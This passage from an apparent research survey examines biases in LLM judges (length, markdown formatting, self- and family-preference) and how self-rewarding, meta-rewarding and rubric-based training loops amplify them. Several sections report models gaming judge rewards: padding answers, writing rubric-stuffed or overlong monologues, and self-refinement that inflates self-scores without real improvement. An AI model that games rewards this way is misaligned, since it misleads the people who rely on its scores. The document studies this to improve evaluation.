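| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 characters |
| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 characters |

The win rate doubled, and the answers became more than twice as long.

### How much of the gain could come from length?

Length and detail could account for the whole 10.5-point gain from M1 to M3. In the prompt test by Dubois and colleagues, asking the June 2023 GPT-4 for detail instead of brevity raised its raw win rate by 13.8 points without any training. M1's answers were also only about half as long as the baseline's, while M3's were longer. Still, the comparison with GPT-4 shows only that a gain of this size is possible without a better model. A length-controlled win rate would have helped, but AlpacaEval did not adopt one until two months after the paper appeared.

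The other evidence is mixed. GPT-4 preferred M3 to M2 on 47.7% of 256 test prompts and M2 to M3 on 12.5%, but its judgments there are also biased toward longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. Later models beat the fine-tuned baseline by growing margins, though length may have swayed the researchers too. On tests with fixed answers, where longer responses don't earn higher scores, scores fell slightly. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, went from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. The training prompts had little to do with math, so this drop doesn't rule out an improvement in chat answers.

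Yuan and colleagues also used a judge from outside the loop to decide when to stop training. Claude 2 compared the model's answers every 200 steps, so a second judge that may have been biased toward long answers influenced the result. The researchers noted that length may have contributed to the gains and called their findings preliminary.

### How a slight preference compounds

Suppose a model writes two equally good answers to each prompt, one 25% shorter than its average and one 25% longer. If its average is 200 words, the answers have 150 and 250 words. Suppose the model then judges them and picks the longer one 60% of the time, while a fair judge would pick it half the time. The preferred answers then average 0.6 × 250 + 0.4 × 150 = 210 words.

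If training raises the model's average answer to 210 words, the next two answers are about 158 and 263 words long, and the preferred ones average 220.5 words. After ten rounds the average is 326 words, 63% more than at the start, although the judge still prefers the longer answer 60% of the time and the answers are no better.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of problem by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

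judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In this account, reward hacking is training that raises the part of the reward that comes from bias. Training with a separate judge that had the same 60% preference for longer answers would have lengthened the model's answers just as much. When the model judges itself, there is also a risk that the preference changes from round to round.

The answers from Yuan and colleagues' model lengthened much faster than those in the example, by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. One reason may be that DPO also pushes a model away from the rejected answers, so it can overshoot the length of the preferred ones.

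DPO can also favor longer answers independently of the judge. It gives each answer an internal reward, which is the sum of how much more probable each token is under the model being trained than under the frozen copy. If each token contributes 0.01, the reward is 1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 3 for an answer of 300 tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, avoids this by using the average per token instead of the sum. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the internal reward of standard DPO is only weakly related to length on the training data but substantially related to it on answers the trained model writes. The growth in length from M1 to M3 therefore cannot all be attributed to the judge.

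*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two DPO runs that used different methods to choose the preferred answers. When GPT-4o chose, the trained model's AlpacaEval answers were about 200 characters longer than when the larger model's answer always counted as better. Since both runs used DPO, the difference probably comes from GPT-4o's choices.

If a judge prefers short answers, repeated training on its verdicts can make a model's answers shorter instead of longer. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model sound more like a person talking. The judge preferred the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs on which its verdicts agreed. The median answer had 151 characters after the first round of DPO and 75 after the second, when the researchers rejected the model. Training on pairs of nearly equal length still shortened the answers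 to 170 characters, because casual language tends to be brief. Mixing a little supervised fine-tuning into DPO kept the median at 213.

### Training the judge as well

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that the original loop soon stops improving the model because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, briefly trained it to grade answers, and then ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer eleven times.

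They also gave the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. For each prompt, they took the answer whose grades varied most and had the meta-judge compare each pair of judgments of that answer in both orders. The best and worst judgments became a training pair, just as the best and worst answers did. Only the first two rounds of training included pairs of judgments. The meta-judge also tended to pick longer judgments, so they dropped pairs whose preferred judgment was longer than about 1,000 characters.

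### Choosing a shorter answer when grades are close

To keep answers from getting longer, Wu and colleagues changed how they chose the training pairs. They took a fraction ρ of the gap between the highest and lowest grades, treated all answers within that distance of the highest grade as equally good, and chose the shortest as the preferred answer. The rejected answer was the longest of those within the same distance of the lowest grade.

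Suppose five answers have grades of 4.5, 4.4, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, and lengths of 300, 220, 150, 260 and 180 words. The highest and lowest grades differ by 1.5 points.

| ρ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 300 words, grade 4.5 | 180 words, grade 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 220 words, grade 4.4 | 180 words, grade 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 150 words, grade 4.0 | 260 words, grade 3.5 |

Training on this pair teaches the model to write more without the rule and less with ρ at 0.4. However, setting ρ to 0.4 also shrinks the difference in grade from 1.5 points to 0.5, so the pair carries less information about quality.

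The table below compares meta-rewarding with the original self-rewarding method, which the researchers reran on the same model. The win rates are length-controlled.

| Round | Self-rewarding win rate | Length (characters) | Meta-rewarding win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 1,943 | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1,983 | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 1,940 | 32.7% | 2,001 |
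| 3 | 34.9% | 1,967 | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2,005 | 39.4% | 2,003 |

Meta-rewarding, in which a model judges itself, raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate by 14 points and the length of its answers by only 3%. A model can therefore make large gains on this benchmark by judging itself, without writing much longer answers.

Wu and colleagues' tests support a weaker claim than their statement that the length rule is essential. They varied ρ only in the fourth round. For self-rewarding, raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 shortened the answers from 2,063 characters to 1,806 and cut the raw win rate from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-controlled win rate rose only slightly, from 34.7% to 35.8%. For meta-rewarding, the answers averaged 2,212 characters without the rule and 2,003 with ρ at 0.4, but the paper gives no win rate for the version without it.

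The appendix also shows that the self-rewarding runs set ρ to 0 for the first three rounds. The only other length control the researchers mention is a first-round filter that removed pairs whose preferred answer exceeded 2,500 characters. Length still stayed below 2,000 characters, so something other than the rule kept it down. The starting model already wrote almost twice as much as M1 had, which may have left it less to gain from writing more. Meta-rewarding did need the rule. Its answers kept growing through the third round with ρ at 0.32, and the researchers then raised ρ to 0.4.

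Wu and colleagues also tried an outside judge. When a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters chose the answers in the first round, the length-controlled win rate fell to 24.6%, below the starting point. Wu and colleagues suspect that this reward model had its own length bias.

### The judge drifts too

Training the judge made it more lenient. Wu and colleagues had successive versions of it grade the same set of answers, and the average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over two rounds of training. The meta-judge had begun to favor generous judgments, choosing the one with the higher grade in 63.0% of cases in the first round and 97.7% in the second. When two judgments gave the same grade, the share of cases in which it chose the one shown first rose from 47.8% to 87.8%.

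The gain in judging skill did not last either. Excluding ties, the model's agreement with human rankings rose from 64.6% before the loop to 68.3% after the second round, then fell to 64.8% after the fourth. As the grades cluster near 5, they also become less useful for telling which answer is better. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports the same loss of contrast in the original loop. Its remedy is to take the rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and the preferred ones from a later version.

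More rounds of training can undo the gains. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 8B model that judged its own answers reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.8% in the second round, then fell to 16.9% in the third. Reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed. For Zephyr 7B, the raw win rate barely changed from the first round to the second (17.8% to 17.9%), but the length-controlled win rate fell from 15.4% to 14.1%, as would happen if the answers got longer but no better.

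### Refining one's own text

A model can also come to overrate its own text without any training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied self-refinement, in which a model writes a draft, lists the draft's faults, revises it, and keeps the revision only if it scores the revision higher. They defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the texts.

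One task was translation from Yoruba into English. Each translation starts at 0 and loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, to a minimum of −25. A graduate student scored 50 translations by each model before the first revision and after the tenth.

| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

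The models' scores for the translations rose even though the translations had not measurably improved. In one case, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats. After two revisions, it had raised its score for the translation from −11 to 0, while the human score was still −11.

This growth can occur without favoritism, because the procedure keeps a revision only when the model's score for it goes up. Suppose a revision is no better than the draft, and the judge's errors are random. The procedure keeps the revision only if the error is upward, so errors in the model's favor accumulate and the scores rise even though the judge has no preference for its own text.

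The same applies to a second test, in which the researchers sampled several translations and kept the one the model scored highest. For Llama 2 7B, self-bias rose from 8.8 with one sample to 20.9 with 32. Self-rewarding training uses the same kind of selection, then trains the model on the result. Replacing the judge's own drafts with another model's, as in Roytburg and colleagues' control, would show how much of the rise depends on authorship.

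Self-refinement helped on a task that is easier to check, writing a text that includes about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first drafts and 20% by the fifth revision, after which progress stalled. Its own estimate of its progress rose faster than its actual progress. The models' translations improved when a scorer with a correct reference translation listed their faults. Model size also helped, since self-bias leveled off after the fifth revision for the largest Llama 2 model but kept growing for the two smaller ones.

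### Does the growth persist in newer methods?

Answers still get longer in many newer methods, including some with rules meant to prevent it. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen3-8B compare its own answers in pairs and rewarded each answer for its wins. To limit length bias, it counted a win only if the winner's length was within 20% of the loser's, and multiplied each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's.

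This rule weakens a preference for length but may not cancel it. If an answer is 15% longer than its rival and wins 60% of the time, its wins are worth 0.6 / 1.15 = 0.52 and the shorter answer's wins are worth 0.4 × 1.15 = 0.46, so the longer answer still scores higher.

| Method on Qwen3-8B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4% | – | – |
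| Self-rewarding | 51.3% | 53.7% | 3,074 |
| Meta-rewarding | 54.7% | 55.9% | 3,081 |
| SERL | 59.9% | 69.9% | 3,017 |

SERL gained 7.5 points after controlling for length, so longer answers don't fully explain its improvement. But its answers were about as long as those from the two older methods, and its win rate was 10 points lower with length control than without. The older methods gained little or nothing in this comparison, though Ou and colleagues left out the initial training on human-labeled data that both had originally used.

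Rubrics have not stopped answers from getting longer. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, with the model grading its own answers against the criteria. In a comparison run, a frozen copy of the original model did the grading. Answers grew to the limit of 6,144 tokens in both runs, but reached it sooner with self-grading. As scored by GPT-4.1, performance on HealthBench's hard questions rose from 14.7% to 44.6% with the frozen grader and to as much as 50.0% with self-grading. The answers became more complete but less concise, less clear and less readable.

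Much of this growth in length comes from the rubrics, whichever model applies them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of the weight in HealthBench's criteria rewards an answer for containing something. In the rubrics used for training, the share was 90%. When a Qwen2.5 7B model was trained on medical questions, its answers became much longer even though the judge was a different, stronger model. Three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model about 1 point higher for completeness on a 7-point scale, 2.9 points lower for conciseness and 0.9 points lower for factual correctness.

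Making answers shorter does not necessarily improve them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one version of rubric training shortened answers by 42% without making them more appropriate to the question. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to continue conversations, with a small Qwen model as the judge. The trained model wrote implausibly long monologues, and when the researchers added a length term to the reward, it learned other ways to get high scores from the judge.

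*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared many judges in the same training setup. With every judge, the average answer to legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, the limit was cutting off between 35% and 96% of answers. The training did not penalize the model for drifting away from its original version, which may have made this growth easier.

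Training a model on its own judgments can also make it perform worse. When Qwen3 8B learned from its own grades on HealthBench, its score on the hard questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and its answers lengthened little or slowly. Smaller Qwen3 models trained with the same judge also ended below their starting scores, so self-judging alone can't explain the drop, and Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. Before training, Qwen3 8B had agreed with three stronger models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did (0.76 for both, where 1 is perfect agreement). With Gemma as the judge, Qwen3 8B's score roughly doubled to 0.34.

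## Do judges from different vendors prefer the same length and formatting?

Judges from different vendors often share a preference for formatted answers, but they have differed on length. This matters because comparing two judges can't reveal a bias they share. The best evidence on formatting comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. Researchers have also tested length on judges released in 2026, which no longer seem to reward padding.

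### Comparing answers with the same content

In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik tested five judges from four vendors on pairs of answers built to have the same content. For the formatting test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions in two versions, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, lists and bold type. A markdown version of the note to the neighbor might have the heading "Barking at night" and two bullet points instead of two sentences. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. The score is

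formatting score = share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for prose

A judge that picks markdown 80% of the time, prose 10% and a tie 10% scores +0.70. The length score works the same way, with longer answers in place of markdown. For the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers without adding facts. Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length.

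| Judge | Formatting score | Length score | Chose complete answer over cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10, which could be chance, because with 50 questions a score near zero can be off by up to about 0.28 in either direction. Self-preference is unlikely to explain the preference for markdown, even for the Gemini judges, because the same model wrote both versions. Position can't explain it, because each version came first half the time.

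### Do people prefer markdown too?

Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions for 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that four of the judges are biased and that GPT-4o matches people.

Two people are a very small sample, especially since one of them designed the study. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give, so neither version was clearly better to read. Soumik puts the margin of error on the 57% figure at 13 points. The two Gemini models and Claude are well above 70%, the top of that range.

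The comparison is less certain for Llama. It picked markdown in 73% of these pairs and prose in 3%, for a score of +0.70, far above its +0.40 on the full set. The original pairs always showed markdown first, and only the mirrored copies reversed the order. If the 30 pairs came from the originals alone, position bias could explain part of Llama's preference in them.

Much larger sets of votes suggest that people like formatting somewhat. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 contests on Compar:IA, a French site where visitors compare two models' answers. Answers with more formatting tended to win, but much of this link disappeared after the analysis controlled for length. Bold type was still associated with winning. Like LMSYS's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, this one can't show that bold type caused the wins.

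### The split on length

The five judges differed more on length. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the longer answer, and their scores are too high to be chance. Claude's −0.12 and GPT-4o's −0.04 are both compatible with no preference at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24 narrowly so. The 0.56 gap between Llama and Claude is very unlikely to be chance, so at least some of these judges do treat length differently. It is less clear that Claude prefers short answers, as Soumik suggests. (One summary in the paper still says that all five judges prefer concise answers. That claim comes from an earlier calculation that confused length with position.)

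In 16 of the 50 test pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik counted words and scored whichever answer was actually longer, but in those 16 pairs that was the original rather than a padded copy. The length score therefore measures a preference for longer text in general rather than for filler.

The split also depended on the prompt. Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step and score five criteria, and ran each pair in both orders. With this setup, all five judges favored the longer answer. Claude's length-preference score rose from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. "Claude prefers short answers" may therefore describe only one model under one prompt.

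All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer over the cut one, so the judges that did not reward expansion weren't ignoring length. This test was easy, though, because the complete answers averaged 485 words and the cut ones 182, and a reader could often see that something was missing.

### Preferences change between models

Models from the same vendor can differ as much as models from different vendors. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's main model before GPT-4o. For each feature, such as bold type, they paired 200 answers that contained it with copies that had it removed. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs, with emoji in 86.8% and with lists in 75.8%.

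On Soumik's scale, GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% preference for bold type converts to +0.79 and its 75.8% preference for lists to +0.52, while GPT-4o scored +0.10 for markdown as a whole. The two studies used different answers and prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that OpenAI's models changed. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2 and the first version of Arena-Hard-Auto, so its preference for formatting influenced many published scores.

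More capable judges also seem less sensitive to padding. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with four successive releases from MiniMax. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, and padded answers with a fixed piece of harmless filler. Length bias fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

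The smallest Qwen3 model picked the better answer in only 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs, slightly worse than guessing. A judge that can't tell which answer is better has little except surface features to base its choice on, so its high score is weak evidence about capable judges. The comparison with MiniMax also changes both vendor and ability. Yang, Hou and Yang describe the pattern as an association and do not claim to know its cause. But the MiniMax models still responded to filler, so upgrading a judge reduced this bias without removing it.

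### Judges released in 2026

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested how padding an answer affects the choices of five judges from 2026 and two older ones. They used 500 math and science questions, each with two correct answers by GPT-4 Turbo, one clear and one deliberately less clear. GPT-4 Turbo then padded one of the two answers with redundant phrases. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each judge chose an answer after it was padded.

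| Judge | Padding on the less clear answer | Padding on the clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |

All five 2026 judges, from four vendors, chose an answer less often when it was padded. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, as it had in the 2023 MT-Bench study, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, as in Soumik's test. The drops in the last column are well above the number of verdicts that changed when the researchers repeated a prompt. The drops in the middle column are small partly because these judges chose the less clear answer in only about 2% to 6% of cases before the padding, which left little room for a drop.

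Lukassen and colleagues count the drops as bias because the padded answer is still correct and the prompt tells judges to ignore length. But that answer was better because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so a fair judge might change some of its verdicts. The instruction to ignore length may also have made the judges penalize padding more than they would under an ordinary prompt. The results are good evidence that padding a correct answer no longer helps it with these judges, but weaker evidence that they penalize length itself.

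The same judges agreed on other matters of style. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, each judge chose it 55 to 77 points less often. An invented citation in the better answer made them choose it 32 to 39 points less often. The judges also tended to change their verdicts on the same items. Some emotional rewrites reversed nearly every judge's verdict, and others reversed almost none. This is a stronger form of agreement than similar averages. The judges might share a taste, or some of the rewrites might have made the answer worse. No people rated these answers, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

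Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found hardly any link between length and verdict in 21 judges from nine providers. They used 2,391 pairs of ordinary MT-Bench answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice, where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

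The 21 judges include all five of Soumik's. Llama 3.3 70B clearly favored longer answers in his test but had a correlation of 0.001 here, possibly because ordinary answers differ in quality, so length affects the judge's choice less. The correlation is also not adjusted for quality. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, a fair judge should choose them more often, so a correlation near zero could mean that the judge slightly penalizes length. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and warn against concluding that length bias is gone.

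Some recent judges do favor long answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer answers to research questions. The study controlled for some other features of the answers, but the longer ones may still have been more useful, as can happen with most ordinary answers.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges would choose a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one. Each of the 500 pairs had a correct math answer in plain text and a wrong one with typeset equations, step headings and labels. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 97.6% of pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%, so formatting rarely led these judges to choose a wrong answer. The study doesn't report accuracy for the same pairs without the formatting, so some of the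 errors may be ordinary mistakes in checking math.

This result is compatible with Soumik's, because a judge can reject a well-formatted wrong answer and still choose the formatted version when both answers are right. The preference between right answers may matter more on leaderboards, where competing models often give answers of similar quality. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Lukassen and colleagues tested 2026 judges on formatting with the content held equal, so it is unclear whether newer models still have the strong preference for markdown.

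### Why might the judges agree?

Judges from different vendors might share a preference because the vendors used similar data about what people like, trained on one another's output, or drew on the same web text, or because the formatting does help readers. Only the first explanation, similar data about what people like, has direct experimental support. Vendors publish little about their training data, so experiments can show that a cause could produce the preference but can't show that it did in Gemini or Claude.

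Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of preference data can make a reward model favor formatted answers. They removed all the answers with bold type or lists from a public collection of preference pairs and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the rest. Given pairs that differed only in formatting, it chose the version with lists 51.0% of the time and the version with bold type 57.5%. They then trained new reward models after adding just 0.7% more data, in which the formatted answer was marked as better. The figure rose to 77.5% for lists and, in a separate run, to 88.0% for bold type.

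Human votes could easily contain a signal of that size. In a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answers also had more bold type and lists. Training can then exaggerate a mild preference, as Singhal and colleagues found for length in reward models. Something similar may happen with citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, people favored answers that cited a wider variety of sources, and judges based on four different models favored them more strongly.

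Similar human data alone would not explain why Soumik's judges agreed on formatting but split on length. Some vendors may have corrected for length bias, a known problem since 2023, and paid less attention to formatting, but none of these studies tests this.

The evidence that vendors' models learned the preference from one another is weaker. They could have learned it from the GPT-4 preference labels in UltraFeedback, which many open models have trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these models, Zephyr 7B, by using its DPO reward as a judge. It slightly favored links, which were also more common in the answers GPT-4 had preferred, so it may have learned that preference from the labels. But it favored exclamation marks more strongly, although they were slightly less common in GPT-4's preferred answers. It preferred answers without bold type and was neutral on lists. GPT-4 had scored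 the UltraFeedback answers separately for qualities such as truthfulness, which may have kept its usual formatting preferences from affecting the labels.

Training on another model's text, rather than its labels, could have a similar effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that when two models were trained on the same conversations, each favored its own output over the other's less strongly. Their experiment did not measure formatting, and nobody has traced a link through training text between the Google, Anthropic and Meta judges in Soumik's study. GPT-4o's near-neutral score doesn't rule out such a link, since the other models could have been trained on GPT-4 Turbo's text instead.

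The shared preference may start even earlier, in the web text that models are trained on. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points out that GitHub, Stack Exchange and many documentation sites use markdown, and that quality filters for training data tend to keep pages from such sites. Models could then learn to associate markdown with good writing before any preference training. The paper acknowledges that nobody has published the share of markdown in these datasets, so the idea is plausible but untested.

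Judges might also prefer markdown because it makes some answers easier to use. Soumik's results by topic offer some support for this.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
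| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Every judge's score was lowest for creative writing, where headings and bullet points are usually out of place. Most scores were much higher for math and factual questions, where a list of steps can help. Each figure comes from only ten questions, but the pattern is similar across vendors. GPT-4o's overall +0.10 averages a preference for markdown on some topics and for prose on others, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4o was indifferent to formatting.

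The same pattern would appear if the judges had merely learned that technical writing usually has headings and lists. Claude's score of +1.00 means that it chose markdown for all ten math questions in both orders. That is hard to justify by readability when the two human raters barely agreed on which version was better. But Soumik did not report the raters' choices by topic, so the raters may also have preferred markdown for math.

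## Does changing the judge's vendor, or using several, remove the bias?

Switching to a judge from another vendor removes any bonus the old judge gave its own answers. But the new judge may favor its own answers instead, and any preference the two judges share remains. A panel, which combines the verdicts of several judges, dilutes a bias that only one of them has. Both remedies help less than one might expect from the number of vendors, because capable models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

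### Same order, different scores

Dubois and colleagues had models from three vendors judge answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline each time. The table has a row for each judge, showing the win rates of the other four models. The baseline's win rate is always 50%.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
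| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and Mistral Large placed two rivals above itself. This is the strongest argument for not worrying about the judge's vendor. Dubois and colleagues concluded from this preliminary test that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

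But the gaps between the models did change. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo judged, by 15.1 when Opus judged, and by 2.0 when Mistral Large judged. Opus and Mistral Large each shifted the gap in their own favor. Mistral Large also gave every other model a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo did, so self-preference does not explain all of the 45.5% win rate it gave itself. The order stayed the same because these five models differ a lot in quality. Two models a point or two apart could easily have changed places.

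### Separating family preference from quality

*Who Judges Matters* measured family preference in four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared all six pairings of the answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers. In the study, a judge's "support" for a family is its average verdict for that family, with a verdict that changes with the order counted as half a win.

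The obvious test is whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. But a judge from the best family should do that even if it is fair. To see how quality enters, write the support that judge j gives family c as

support(j, c) = 0.5 + q_c + p_jc

Here q_c is how far family c is above or below average across all four judges, and p_jc is any extra support it gets from judge j. By definition, the q values sum to zero over the families, and the p values sum to zero over the families for each judge and over the judges for each family.

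For a judge from family f, the support for its own family is 0.5 + q_f + p_ff, and the average for the other three families is 0.5 − (q_f + p_ff)/3. Subtracting gives

same judge, different families: 4/3 × (q_f + p_ff)

Quality is still in the result. The alternative is to keep the family fixed and change the judge. The other three judges' average support for family f is 0.5 + q_f − p_ff/3, so subtracting gives

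same family, different judges: 4/3 × p_ff

Now q_f has dropped out, because all the judges saw the same answers.

The two methods give different results for Qwen. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a support of 0.620. A judge's four support figures always add up to 2, so it gave the other three families an average of (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460. Qwen's family preference is therefore 16.0 points by the first method. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 on average, so the preference is only 7.6 points by the second method. The remaining 8.4 points arose because Qwen's answers did well with every judge.

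| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift (second method) | First method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 points | 16 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 points | 6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 points | 6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 points | 0 points |

Yi had the weakest answers, and the first method did not show its judge's preference at all. With the second method, Yi and Qwen have the same lift. The average lift across the four families is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

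### How solid is the 6.7 points?

To check quality independently, two language-technology researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They reached the same verdict on 266. Adding that verdict to a regression on the matched pairs barely changed the family coefficient, which went from 0.370 to 0.382. With or without the verdict, coming from the judge's own family multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.45. The researchers disagreed on a third of the pairs, so their labels could have missed small differences in quality.

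The second method also assumes that all four judges respond to quality equally strongly, and they probably don't. A judge that tossed a coin would give every family a support of 0.5. That is 7.9 points more than the other judges gave Yi, so Yi's lift of 7.6 might only reflect an indecisive judge. Coin tossing could also explain about half of Gemma's lift, but none of Qwen's or Llama's, because the other judges already gave those families more than 0.5. However, the Qwen judge was the most consistent of the four, which could explain some of Qwen's lift, since a consistent judge tends to give a strong family more support than an erratic one does.

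The judges were erratic, changing 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. The Gemma judge changed 78.8%. A judge that ignored position and picked its favorite with probability p each time would change its verdict in 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is at most half, so the Gemma judge must have relied heavily on position. Inconsistent verdicts count as half a win for each side, which hides any real family preference in those pairs. The average lift was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but these pairs come disproportionately from the steadier judges. The true lift could therefore be above or below 6.7 points. Its direction is more certain, since 72 other ways of running the analysis all gave a positive average, from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

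Familiar wording may account for much of the preference. The average perplexity of an answer's first 400 characters was about 2 when the judge came from the same family and about 4 when it didn't. Once the regression included this difference in predictability, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Some other trait of an answer could make it both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge, so the drop doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the preference.

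### Does a lift of this size matter?

The study compared its 6.7-point result with the gaps between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2 in May 2026. The median gap in length-controlled win rate was 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7. This suggests that family preference can be large compared with the differences people use to rank leading models. However, the two scales differ, so the comparison doesn't show that a Qwen judge would move a Qwen model up six places.

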